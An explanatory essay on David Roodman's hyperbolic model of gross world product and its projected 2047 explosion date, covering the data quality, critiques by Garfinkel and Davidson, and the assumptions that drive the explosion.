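# David Roodman's caveats about his hyperbolic growth model

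## Roodman's growth model and its prediction for 2047

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, fitted a mathematical model to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model tracks the estimates closely over those twelve thousand years. In its projections beyond 2019, GWP reaches infinity, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman recognised that infinite output is impossible, and was puzzled that "good models of the past project an impossible future", as he wrote in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

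Roodman usually checks other people's evidence. The staff biography *David Roodman*, from Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's later name), describes him as a senior advisor with a mathematics degree from Harvard who looks for faults in the research behind proposed grants. His colleague Holden Karnofsky called him "the gold standard for in-depth quantitative research", according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up?*. Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to want the study. It divides its money among causes as varied as farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the safety of artificial intelligence, and that choice depends partly on how different the future could be from the present. If growth keeps accelerating as it has over the millennia, the future will be very different.

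Roodman published the work in two documents dated 15 June 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* is a blog post for general readers, and *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) is a technical paper with the mathematics, data and full estimates. Roodman (2026) posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv only in May 2026, but it still has its 2020 date and its data end in 2019, so the posting is not a new estimate.

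The paper's subtitle, "An outside view", uses a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An outside view is a judgement based on long-run historical patterns, while an inside view is based on the particulars of the present case. On the inside view, world economic growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, because population growth is slowing, American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and the countries that grow much faster are mostly catching up with richer ones. Roodman wanted to compare this with an outside view, which is where the 2047 date comes from. He wrote that to investigate an outside view "is not to presume that it should dominate other views", and he hoped to learn from the disagreements between the two.

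### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays the same. An economy that grows by 3% every year doubles about every 23 years, however large it has become. Its size has no upper limit, but it is finite on any given date.

Hyperbolic growth, which Roodman usually calls "superexponential", is growth whose percentage rate rises with size. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and modelled output becomes infinite at a finite date, called the "explosion".

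The historical series looks much more like the second kind. Roodman starts it at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power. By his figures, which are necessarily rough for ancient times, GWP then took about six thousand years to double. It doubled in a little over sixty years from 1820, and in nineteen years from 2000.

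### The equation and a worked example

Without its random part, the model is one line:

growth rate = *s* × GWP^*B* + *δ*

The growth rate is the proportional increase in GWP per year. *B* is the scale effect, the exponent that sets how strongly the growth rate rises with the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if *B* is zero and hyperbolic if *B* is positive. The rationale for a positive *B* is that a larger economy can produce more new ideas, which everyone can use at the same time. The multiplier *s* stands for reinvestment, meaning how much of its output the world puts back into the sources of production and how productive that investment is. The last term, *δ* (delta), is a constant rate of gain if positive, or of wear and loss if negative. It is exogenous, meaning it is set outside the model and does not respond to GWP.

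Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the data and got median explosion dates between 2041 and 2073. He "mildly" preferred the version that gives 2047. It begins in 10,000 BCE, well after language emerged, which he thought had changed the character of human development. It also uses one observation per decade after 1950 instead of annual ones, because short-term fluctuations in annual data could make the estimate of *B* too low. In this version, *s* is 0.000147, *B* is 0.552 and *δ* is −0.0000337, with GWP in billions of dollars.

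The following calculation does not appear in the paper, but it uses only those estimates. GWP in 2019 was 73,640 billion dollars. Raised to the power 0.552, that is about 486, and multiplying by *s* gives 0.0714, or growth of about 7.1% a year. Subtracting delta lowers this by only three thousandths of a percentage point. Delta mattered more when the economy was tiny. For 10,000 BCE, when GWP was $1.6 billion, it reduces the growth rate by nearly a fifth, to 0.016% a year.

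The growth rate doubles whenever GWP rises by a factor of 2^(1/0.552), or about 3.5. Once delta is small enough to ignore, the time left before the explosion is 1 / (*B* × current growth rate). Here that is 1 / (0.552 × 0.0714), or 25.4 years from mid-2019, which puts the explosion at around 2045.

| GWP (trillion 1990 dollars) | Year reached | Growth rate per year | Years to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
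| 74 | 2019 | 7.1% | 8.1 |
| 147 | 2027 | 10.5% | 5.5 |
| 295 | 2033 | 15.4% | 3.8 |
| 589 | 2036 | 22.5% | 2.6 |

Each interval in the last column is about 0.68 times the one above it. Intervals that keep shrinking this way add up to a finite total, the same 25.4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before a fixed date.

In Roodman's own data, GWP rose by 2.9% between 2018 and 2019, well under half the rate that the fitted curve gives for an economy of that size. This gap is much of the reason the predicted date is so near. If *s* is lowered until growth in 2019 matches the actual 2.9%, with the scale effect unchanged, the formula puts the explosion in the early 2080s.

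### Randomness and simulated histories

A smooth curve cannot represent disruptions such as the Black Death or the fall of Rome. Roodman therefore built his model with the stochastic calculus, which adds chance to ordinary calculus and which economists use to price financial options. The model gives a distribution of possible histories instead of a single path. At each instant, a small random shock pushes gross world product up or down, and growth continues from the new level. A setback therefore has lasting effects, because a smaller economy grows more slowly.

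A fourth number, *σ* (sigma), sets the strength of the shocks. Their typical size also changes with GWP, by a rule that Roodman chose because it lets him write the model's probabilities as exact formulas. He noted that this rule makes the model inflexible because the same exponent *B* has to govern both the trend and the shocks, so the model's estimate of how random economic history has been may be wrong.

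To produce one simulated history, or "rollout", a computer starts from the GWP of 10,000 BCE and applies the equation step by step with a new series of shocks, so every rollout is different. Roodman invites the reader to imagine that somebody invents the wheel a thousand years early in one rollout, while nobody ever invents it in another. Takeoff came at very different times in the twenty rollouts he plotted in the blog post. One exploded by 3000 BCE, and others still had not done so by 5000 CE. He then ran 10,000 rollouts, varying the parameters slightly to allow for imprecision in the estimates. The model describes the past well in the sense that actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated paths.

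Roodman had hoped that randomness would soften the paradox by making the explosion possible but not inevitable. In the model, a run of bad shocks can prevent the explosion by leaving an economy so small that depreciation outweighs reinvestment and it dwindles. Under the preferred fit, this almost never happens. Roodman puts the chance of no eventual explosion at 1.63 × 10^-10, or about one in six billion, for a world that starts in 10,000 BCE, and at about 10^-69 for a world that has already reached the GWP of 2019.

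The median explosion year, by which half of the simulated futures have exploded, is 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. That is about two years later than the date calculated without randomness. On balance, random shocks delay the explosion because a fall in GWP lengthens the remaining wait by more than an equal rise shortens it.

Both the standard error and the 10^-69 probability assume that the equation is correct. The standard error measures how precisely the data determine the median year if GWP follows this law, and 10^-69 is a probability within the model, which shouldn't be read as the odds for the real economy. Roodman described explosion as nearly certain "in the mathematical world of the best-fit model", and he took the infinity as a sign of instability in human affairs, not as a literal forecast.

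### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The equation had already failed famously once. In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They used the same growth law, but without delta or the random shocks, and with world population in place of GWP. As Roodman retells their argument, if two groups each grow exponentially at 2% a year, so does their total, whether or not the groups ever meet. But people do meet and copy one another's innovations, so a larger population may grow faster. When they fitted the law to about 2,000 years of population estimates, it gave an infinite population late in 2026.

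The precision of von Foerster's doomsday date, Friday, November 13, 2026, was a joke. Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026), quoting a retrospective report in *Science*, gives the actual solution as 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That decimal falls in mid-November, and von Foerster picked Friday the thirteenth. It was also his birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

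That Friday has now passed. The equation implied more than 25 billion people by 2020, but the world has a little over 8 billion. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its projections stayed relatively accurate through the 1980s and began to falter only around 1993. Roodman notes that the population growth rate peaked much earlier, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and then fell by half. Cohen says the equation failed because von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children.

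The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by Slashdot, calls the episode a cautionary tale about extrapolating from exceptional circumstances. Rocha (2026) replies in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the 1960 article was tongue in cheek, and that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to hold population down. Roodman had also read the date as a joke. This seems right about the authors' intent, but it does little to defend the equation, which had fitted two thousand years of data and went wrong within a few decades.

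Roodman wrote that seeing such a grand projection go off track so quickly "should instill humility in anyone trying to predict the human trajectory". His own results give another reason for humility. When he fitted his model to population data up to 2019, the median explosion year was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Some sixty years of additional data, a different method and a longer series had together moved the predicted date by about 150 years.

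Roodman nevertheless thought that laughing at the 1960 article was an incomplete response. Growth in total output had slowed less than growth in population, partly because China and other poor countries were catching up with rich ones. Some earlier slowdowns had also ended in a burst of innovation. Roodman wrote that "it's impossible to be sure" whether the latest one is different.

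## How far the historical data support the curve

Roodman's GWP series spans twelve thousand years, and he acknowledges that the figures before 1500 are reconstructions rather than measurements. His result holds up under the errors he tests for, but he tests for only some of the errors his sources are likely to contain.

### How Roodman built the series

GWP at each date is population multiplied by output per person. For population between 10,000 BCE and 1400 CE, Roodman relies on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 *Atlas of World Population History*. From 1500 he mostly uses estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, who also supplies output per person for 1 CE, 1000 CE and the years from 1500. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman assumes output per person of $400 a year, which is Maddison's figure for bare subsistence.

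Roodman fills most of the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, income per person therefore rises only 17%, from $400 to $467, while population grows 42-fold, so nearly all the growth in the GWP series over that period comes from population. Roodman points out that the method also goes wrong at the Black Death. Average incomes in Europe are thought to have risen after the plague, but in the series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400 because population fell.

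Published totals for world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that this agreement is weak evidence of their accuracy because authors have copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), the economist Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their estimates. He judged that for most countries the figures before 1500 are "little more than guesses". For Burma, their evidence was a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet they give populations back to 400 BCE. They assigned the same growth between 1 and 1000 CE to 35% of countries. Maddison's figures are not an independent check, because he reproduced McEvedy and Jones's numbers for many places before 1500.

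Guinnane found that McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for 1 CE partly by saying that it fit an exponentially rising curve. A model fitted to such data will partly recover what the compilers assumed. Here they assumed a steady growth rate, so they may have hidden an acceleration as easily as created one. Guinnane also found that they tended to infer a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. Roodman then infers income from population, so the ancient part of the series depends twice on prior assumptions about the ancient economy.

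To allow for uncertainty, Roodman takes error ranges from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use built for climate modelling. They are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% from 2000. HYDE's compilers do not say how likely the true values are to fall within these ranges. Roodman weights each observation by 1 / (1 + 2*h*²), where *h* is the error range as a fraction. A figure for 10,000 BCE counts one third as much as a modern one, a figure for 1 CE a little under half, and a figure for 1700 almost nine tenths.

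His rough justification for this formula assumes that the errors at successive dates are independent. That is hard to reconcile with Guinnane's account, in which McEvedy and Jones often worked backwards from later figures and seem to have chosen a round growth rate first.

### How far the explosion date moves

The table collects the results for GWP from Roodman's paper. "Annual" and "ten-yearly" describe the data after 1950.

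| Data used | Scale effect (*B*) | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual | 0.518 | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, ten-yearly | 0.630 | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual | 0.429 | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly (preferred) | 0.552 | 2047 |
| Preferred, all figures lowered by their error | 0.492 | 2050 |
| Preferred, all figures raised by their error | 0.616 | 2043 |
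| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| De Long's series from 10,000 BCE, ending in 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |

Roodman multiplied every GWP figure by *e*^−*h* for the fifth row and by *e*^*h* for the sixth. This lowers or raises the figure for 10,000 BCE by a factor of 2.7 and leaves recent figures almost unchanged. The median year moves by only three or four years, so he describes the results as "not sensitive" to such errors.

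The last row uses a series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated ancient incomes from the rate of population growth. De Long also added a fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000 to account for better and more varied goods. Roodman ended both series in 2000 to compare them fairly. De Long's series puts the explosion in 2022.

The row above it is more damaging, because extending the data from 2000 to 2019 moves the median explosion year from 2031 to 2047. That shift is much larger than the one Roodman got from nearly tripling his oldest figure, so the date depends mostly on recent growth, where the observations have an error of about 1%.

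The choice of variable matters even more. When Roodman fitted the model to GWP per person, the median explosion year was 2028, but the fit was poor. Half of the histories it simulates from 10,000 BCE explode by about 6800 BCE. He considers the model less suitable for income per person, which people cannot reinvest separately from population, so this result is weaker evidence against the GWP estimate than it might seem.

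### The errors these tests leave out

Roodman's shifts move every date in the same direction, by an amount that shrinks steadily towards the present. They do not account for an isolated error at a single date, which could change the shape of the early curve.

The figure for 1 CE shows how much can turn on a single number. In Roodman's series, GWP grows by an average of 0.039% a year over the ten thousand years before 1 CE, and by 0.083% a year from then until 1500. The rate more than doubles, as a hyperbola requires. Now suppose that GWP in 1 CE was really 75% higher, the top of the range he adopts, and leave the other figures alone. The two rates become 0.045% and 0.046%. The acceleration has gone, and growth looks exponential for eleven and a half thousand years. (This calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only Roodman's figures.)

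The tests also do not account for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong, and Roodman notes in the blog post that his simulations do not either.

Roodman found that moderate errors in the ancient data hardly change the model's explosion date. The surge of the last few centuries largely determines that date, so its stability is poor evidence that the ancient data follow the curve.

### A million years of data

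For the longer version of the series, Roodman added three population figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960, for 1 million, 300,000 and 25,000 BCE. Newer estimates exist, but he doubted they were better. One newer paper gave a population of half a million, but when Roodman multiplied its stated density by its inhabited area, he got almost ten million. Its author readily accepted that the paper probably contained an error.

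With annual data after 1950, the fit to this series gives a 98% chance that an economy starting in 1 million BCE would never take off. Of the 99 simulated histories Roodman plotted from that date, one exploded within a quarter of a million years and the other 98 dwindled. With data every ten years instead, the chance of no takeoff is 61%, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of 51 percentage points.

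Roodman offers two readings of the 98%. The model may be roughly right, in which case civilisation was a fluke. People can only ask the question in a world where civilisation arose, so their existence would not contradict the odds. Or the model may be substantially incomplete, "which surely it is". He argues that the equation cannot represent the pressure of population on income that held early societies near subsistence, and that it applies the same parameters before and after language emerged.

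The second reading seems much better. The preferred fit, which starts in 10,000 BCE, puts the chance of no takeoff at about one in six billion. Depending on the version, then, the same model implies that economic growth was either almost impossible or almost certain. Roodman writes that the model "struggles to reproduce" a million years of near-stasis followed by a few millennia of explosive growth.

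### Where the model fails its own tests

The model passes one test, since Roodman can reject exponential growth with great confidence for all four versions of the series. In the preferred version, *B* is eleven standard errors above zero.

A harder test is whether the randomness in the model resembles the randomness in history. For each date, the model uses the previous observation to give a range of possible GWP values. If the model is correct, the actual values should be spread evenly across these ranges, and a value high in its range at one date should not make a high one at the next date more likely.

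The two versions with annual data fail the tests of both evenness and independence. The preferred version passes the test of evenness (p = 0.489), but Roodman warns that this may be only because its sample of 35 observations gives the test little power. It fails the test of independence (p = 0.007). If the model were right, a pattern this strong would appear less than 1% of the time.

Roodman fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for later dates, each time using only earlier data, and GWP was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913. More recently, GWP has been low compared with the model's predictions. Roodman dates the run of low values from 1960 in the technical paper and from 1990 in the blog post.

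The model errs in the same direction for long stretches, first through the industrial revolution and then through the decades of steady growth after it. A model with independent shocks cannot produce such runs except by luck. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth "broke with the past" and that the model was too inflexible to accommodate such a large and sudden event. He rightly counted it as a virtue that the model could be used to measure its own failure, a check that few earlier studies of long-run growth allowed.

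### Growth since 2019

The curve's most recent error matters most for the forecast. At 2019's GWP, the fitted equation gives growth of about 7% a year, but actual growth was 2.9%.

Continued from 2019, the smooth curve gives growth of about 9.3% in 2025 and 9.9% in 2026, with GWP reaching roughly $132 trillion in 2026. Apart from the pandemic slump of 2020 and the rebound of 2021, the world economy grew by about 3% to 4% a year up to 2025. If growth averaged 3% from 2019, GWP would be about $91 trillion in 2026. The equation predicts 8% growth for an economy of that size, so the gap between predicted and actual growth has widened a little since Roodman wrote.

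A few slow years cannot refute a model that allows for random shocks. But these years extend a run of low values that was already decades long in 2019. Refitting the model to include them would presumably move the projected date past 2047, just as adding the data from 2000 to 2019 moved it later.

### One hyperbola or several phases

The curve is too low for the nineteenth century and too high for the present, which suggests that growth may have changed in steps. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the record fits this pattern at least as well as it fits hyperbolic growth. He had commented on Roodman's drafts and written most of his own study before Roodman published. Roodman mainly tested hyperbolic growth against a constant growth rate, whereas Garfinkel tested it against a single large jump around the industrial revolution, which he called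 a phase transition.

Garfinkel criticized a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, which found that population growth rose in proportion to population, meaning that the exponent *B* in Roodman's notation equals 1. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE derive from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel estimated this exponent from population data, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding one date at a time. The estimate was not significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. For the data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

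The result depended on how Roodman weighted the data. When he gave longer intervals more weight, the exponent was significantly positive for most of the record, though still below 1. This was largely due to one observation, the growth between 10,000 and 5,000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, the exponent again became significant only around the industrial revolution.

He also explained why fitting the whole record cannot distinguish a gradual acceleration from a jump. If an economy did not grow at all before 1700 and then grew by a constant 2% a year, a regression on that history would give an exponent well above zero, although nothing in it is hyperbolic. Roodman's estimate, which is eleven standard errors above zero, likewise shows that growth was much faster at the end of the record than at the beginning, but not that it accelerated gradually.

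Garfinkel had other reasons to favour a jump. Most of the prominent economic historians he had read describe one. The industrial revolution began in Britain, while China, with about thirty times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. This is hard to explain with a theory in which larger populations innovate faster. Economies before coal also got nearly all their energy from plants, by eating them, feeding them to animals or burning them, and this may have set a soft ceiling on growth. For several regions, radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites show short bursts of population growth, often followed by stagnation or decline. Garfinkel thought there was about a one in three chance that these dates are almost useless for the question.

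Roodman's main objection, in the comments on the post, was that Garfinkel had mostly rejected the wrong hypothesis, *B* = 1. Growth is hyperbolic for any *B* above 0, and Roodman's own estimate was about 0.55, so evidence against *B* = 1 did not count against his model. He also complained that "roughly proportional" growth is too vague to test, because Garfinkel had not specified what form the leftover errors should take, and any curve fits any data if the errors can take any form.

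Garfinkel accepted both criticisms. He agreed that whether *B* > 0 was the more important question and that his document could mislead where it mixed the two questions. He had never stated what would count as confirmation, and now proposed the condition that the exponent should not be significantly below 0.5 in accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700. He added that his regressions used simpler assumptions about randomness than Roodman's and had little influence on his views. The poor quality of the data and the accounts of historians influenced him more.

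Roodman conceded that it was "quite plausible" that growth accelerates in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that all of them are in the past. He called the radiocarbon evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's paper. He had built the random model partly to test whether the industrial revolution could be explained as noise around a smooth acceleration, and he found that it could not.

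The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the smooth curve more firmly in the same discussion. He argued that a model with separate growth rates for foraging, farming and industry has more parameters than Roodman's, so it should be preferred only if it fits much better. He thought it fits the data after 1500 terribly, since growth kept rising through those centuries. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few hundred years would produce the same pattern. But Christiano provisionally accepted that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE are too poor to show any acceleration, and said that neither he nor Roodman trusted the explosion dates from the hyperbolic model.

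Garfinkel's interval of −0.2 to 0.5 is probably the fairest summary of the older data. It includes zero, which would mean exponential growth. Its upper end is just below 0.56, Roodman's estimate of *B* for population, and well within that estimate's margin of error. The record before 1700 is compatible with hyperbolic growth but does little to support it. Holden Karnofsky was somewhat more favourable in *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, where he called the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with accelerating growth.

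Treating history as a series of separate phases does not rule out another sharp acceleration. Roodman pointed out that the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 modelled history as a series of exponential phases, expected another phase in which output would double within days or weeks. Garfinkel agreed that two past jumps make a third more likely than not, though less certain than the hyperbola implies. Roodman still objected to the phase model on theoretical grounds. He knew of no simple equation in which the present state of an economy produces such phases, whereas his hyperbola follows from standard growth theory once technology and population depend on output.

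## The assumptions that make the model explode

The 95% confidence range for the explosion runs from 2031 to 2063. Like the simulations, it leaves out what Roodman called "uncertainty about the correct structure of the model". If the equation has the wrong form, the explosion could come well outside that range, or never. The most important question about the equation's form is whether every input to production grows in response to output.

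### Why Solow's economy grows steadily

The standard economic model of growth does not explode. Robert Solow and Trevor Swan built it in the 1950s, when industrial economies had been growing fairly steadily for decades. Roodman draws a version of it as one giant factory with four inputs: labour, capital (such as machines and buildings), human capital (skills and education) and technology (know-how). People consume much of the factory's output and invest the rest in capital and human capital, which gradually wear out.

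Solow made labour and technology exogenous, so they grow at fixed rates whatever the economy does. Capital has diminishing returns. A firm that keeps buying machines for the same workers gains less from each one, so capital cannot grow faster than labour and technology for long. Growth therefore settles at a steady rate that depends on how fast those two inputs grow. Roodman compares technology to a light anchor that drags along the seabed, slowing the ship without stopping it.

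Roodman objects that Solow obtained constant growth by assuming it. Fixing the rate of technical progress implies that a society's wealth doesn't affect how fast it innovates, although richer societies spend more on research. In the technical paper, Roodman shows that if every input responds to output, constant positive growth is "in general impossible". The inputs either grow to infinity in finite time or dwindle towards zero.

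Solow disliked the infinity. He remarked that a quantity eventually exceeding any bound is very different from one exceeding "any stated bound before Christmas".

### Output of 1, 4 and 36

Roodman uses a small example to show how the explosion arises. An economy starts with one unit of each of the four inputs and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labour, capital and human capital is like building a second copy of the world economy, so it doubles output. Technology has also doubled, which makes each copy twice as productive, so output reaches four units a year.

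The next generation has four times as much to reinvest. Each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises to 6 × 6 = 36. Roodman stops there, but another round would raise each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Over the three rounds, output grows by factors of 4, 9 and 49.

If technology stays at one unit while the other inputs respond to output as before, output doubles every generation (1, 2, 4, 8), which is exponential growth. Technology makes the difference between exponential and explosive growth because a second factory needs its own machines and workers but can use the same designs.

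Even the slower series assumes that labour doubles along with everything else. If both technology and labour stay fixed, capital has diminishing returns and growth fades, as in Solow's model.

Roodman defends his one-variable equation as a special case of these standard models, but he cautions that exogenous inputs can keep the whole system from exploding if they matter enough.

### Whether more output still produces more people

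Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that labour is now one of those exogenous inputs, though he accepts that it used to respond to output. When food was scarce, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again.

Davidson cites some evidence for this older feedback from Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were isolated from one another ten thousand years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by original population. The probability of an exact match by luck is one in 120, but large and small regions differ in many other ways that could affect technology.

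Davidson dates the break in the feedback to around 1880, when people in developed countries started having fewer children as they grew richer, a change known as the demographic transition. From then on, more output made people richer and better educated but no longer increased their number. The break came later for the world as a whole. Births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to the United Nations figures that Roodman uses.

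Roodman's model has predicted too much growth since about 1960, which is roughly when fertility fell. Davidson takes these errors as confirmation that accelerating-growth models can be trusted only while population responds to output. That may be too generous to the models, since other changes could also explain a slowdown.

### A test with Roodman's own condition

Roodman's technical paper gives a mathematical condition for instability that can be used to test how much the population assumption matters. In his illustrative multi-factor model, output equals technology multiplied by capital, population and human capital, each raised to the power 0.3, so a 1% rise in capital raises output by about 0.3%. Natural resources, which stay fixed, have the remaining exponent of 0.1.

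The research returns parameter, φ_A, describes how the existing level of technology affects the yield of further research. Negative values mean that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When the output that funds research grows steadily, technology grows 1 / (1 − φ_A) times as fast. If φ_A is −3, for example, technology grows a quarter as fast as output.

Apart from a small correction, Roodman's condition for an explosive tendency then amounts to this:

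1 / (1 − φ_A) + exponents of the other inputs that respond to output > 1

The left side measures the strength of the feedback as the percentage by which output rises once a 1% rise in output has fed through to all the inputs that respond to it. If it is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one, although an economy that starts too small can still decay. If it is below 1, growth needs a continuing push from outside.

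| Inputs that respond to output | Feedback if φ_A is −3 | φ_A needed for explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, capital, human capital, population | 1.15 | above −9 |
| Technology, capital, human capital | 0.86 | above about −1.6 |
| Technology, capital | 0.55 | above about −0.4 |

Roodman's paper gives the threshold of −9. The other figures, including the small correction for technology's effect on fertility and education, do not appear in the paper, but they follow from its condition and parameter values.

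The value of −3 comes from American data for 1930 to 2015. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues had used these data to argue that ideas are getting harder to find, and Roodman recalculated their estimate for his model. He compared the result with −9 and concluded that even this pessimistic figure leaves the economy explosive. That is correct if population responds to output, but if population is exogenous, −3 is well below the threshold of −1.6 and the explosion disappears. Bloom's original calculation, which measures research effort differently, gives −2.1, which is also below that threshold.

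Other values of φ_A would give a different answer. Roodman uses −0.5 in his simulations, following earlier work by the economist Charles Jones. At that value, the model explodes even with exogenous population, as long as human capital responds to output. His fit to twelve thousand years of GWP implies a value of about 0.2, at which the model explodes in every row of the table. But he derives the 0.2 from a model that assumes all inputs respond to output, so it cannot be used to check that assumption. The American estimate seems a better guide to growth in this century, although it comes from a single country. On that estimate, whether the model explodes depends on whether population responds to output.

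Roodman's multi-factor model accounts for falling fertility. In it, better technology reduces investment in raising people and increases investment in educating them. He gives the two effects equal strength, and population and human capital have the same exponent, so the effects cancel out in the instability condition. Better education therefore fully makes up for lower fertility in the model. It seems optimistic to assume that this will always hold, because there is a limit to how much schooling fits into one life.

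### Davidson's alternative

If accelerating growth ended with the demographic transition, something else has to explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily at about 2% a year since about 1900. Davidson favours "semi-endogenous" models, which Jones introduced in 1995. In these models people produce technology through research, as in Roodman's, but ideas get harder to find and population does not respond to output. Steady growth then requires an ever-growing number of researchers. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that models of this kind explain the recent period.

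Roodman's equations turn into such a model when population is exogenous. With φ_A at −3 and his other parameter values unchanged, output eventually grows 2.1 times as fast as population. World population was growing by about 1% a year when he wrote, so output would grow by about 2.1% a year. That is within the inside view's forecast of 2.5% or less, though the same equations explode when population responds to output. (This calculation is also not in the paper.) If population stops growing, long-run output growth falls to zero. Davidson likewise expects growth to slow over this century if there are no major advances in AI.

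Roodman had considered Jones's proposal that population growth is the source of steady economic growth, and he called it sensible. But he had doubts, because American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person hardly changed. Davidson's account partly resolves this problem, because it depends on the number of researchers, which has grown exponentially. That number can grow faster than the population while a rising share of people go into research. The share cannot rise forever, so the steady growth of the past century may be temporary.

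Davidson also looked for models that explain constant growth without relying on population growth. Nearly all of them work only if some parameter has one exact value, and the smallest change to it sends growth to zero or infinity. He found one serious attempt to avoid this, a 2020 model by Peretto in which new firms continually dilute research spending, but it implies that output would become infinite if a government banned new firms. Roodman was therefore right that constant growth is hard to derive from theory. But this does not make acceleration the default, because growth can also slow down.

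Davidson concedes that if AI systems could replace human workers, people could use output to build more of them, and the supply of labour would respond to output again. In the table's terms, machines that replaced both people and their skills would bring the feedback back to 1.15, even with ideas getting harder to find at the American rate. Davidson adds that a few essential tasks that machines could not do might still hold growth back.

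### The simplifications Roodman names

Roodman lists several other ways his model departs from reality. Correcting some would only stop the model from predicting infinite output, but correcting others could also prevent explosive growth, which Davidson defines as growth of more than 30% a year.

The first simplification is to represent the whole economy with one variable. Roodman justifies this mathematically by arguing that as a system of several inputs nears an explosion, the inputs come to behave like separate one-variable systems that accelerate together. The approximation is worse far from the explosion. He simulated two economies, each with four inputs that respond to output. Both started with one unit of population, but the first had 0.03117 units of every other input and the second had 0.03107. The first economy stagnated for a long time and then exploded around 1800, a date Roodman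 had targeted when choosing the starting values. The second never escaped poverty. Adding inputs therefore does not by itself remove the infinity, but it can make the date depend on differences far too small for historians to measure. It also allows some inputs to be exogenous, which can prevent explosive growth.

The equation explodes even without random shocks, so the rule for those shocks, which Roodman chose for mathematical convenience, doesn't cause the infinity either. A different rule could change the estimated scale effect and the spread of possible dates for the explosion.

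Calculus also requires innovation to happen in infinitely many tiny steps, each of which spreads around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. Roodman thinks the approximation may be good enough for growth of 1% a year, but perhaps not for 1% an hour. With any delay, output stays finite. The 1, 4, 36 example moves in whole generations and never reaches infinity, but it passes three million in the fourth round. Roodman accepts that correcting for delays rules out only the infinity, and that GWP could still become "stupendously big".

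A more serious omission is that people in the model never change their rates of investment in response to new circumstances, let alone in anticipation of them. Roodman says this may do little harm in a model that settles down, but becomes a problem in one that diverges. On his estimates, if the world permanently halved its rate of reinvestment, the wait for the explosion, counted from 2019, would double from about 25 years to 51. To prevent the explosion, the rate would have to keep falling, by half every time GWP rose about 3.5-fold. People could decide to consume more and invest less in this way, which would stop explosive growth as well as the infinity. They could also invest more if returns were rising, which would bring the date forward.

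Finally, the one-variable model places no energy or natural limit on output. Roodman follows the economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly, who stressed that all production depends on usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. Since that flow is finite, it effectively caps output and rules out infinite output. Whether it also rules out explosive growth depends on how far the cap is above present output, and Roodman does not estimate that distance. Davidson considers a limit on productivity and argues that the economy may still be far below it. Even at the limit, he says, a fully automated economy could keep growing exponentially, perhaps very fast, by building more machines. Such growth could last only as long as there was energy to run them.

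### An economy that uses up its resources

Including a fixed stock of natural resources slows growth in Roodman's multi-factor model but does not prevent the explosion. He therefore ran another simulation in which the stock could change. The simulation began from the same values as the economy that exploded around 1800, with one unit of resources. The stock renewed itself by 0.1% a year, much as sunlight replenishes the biosphere, and production used up resources equal to 1% of output. At these rates, the stock starts to shrink once annual output exceeds a tenth of the stock.

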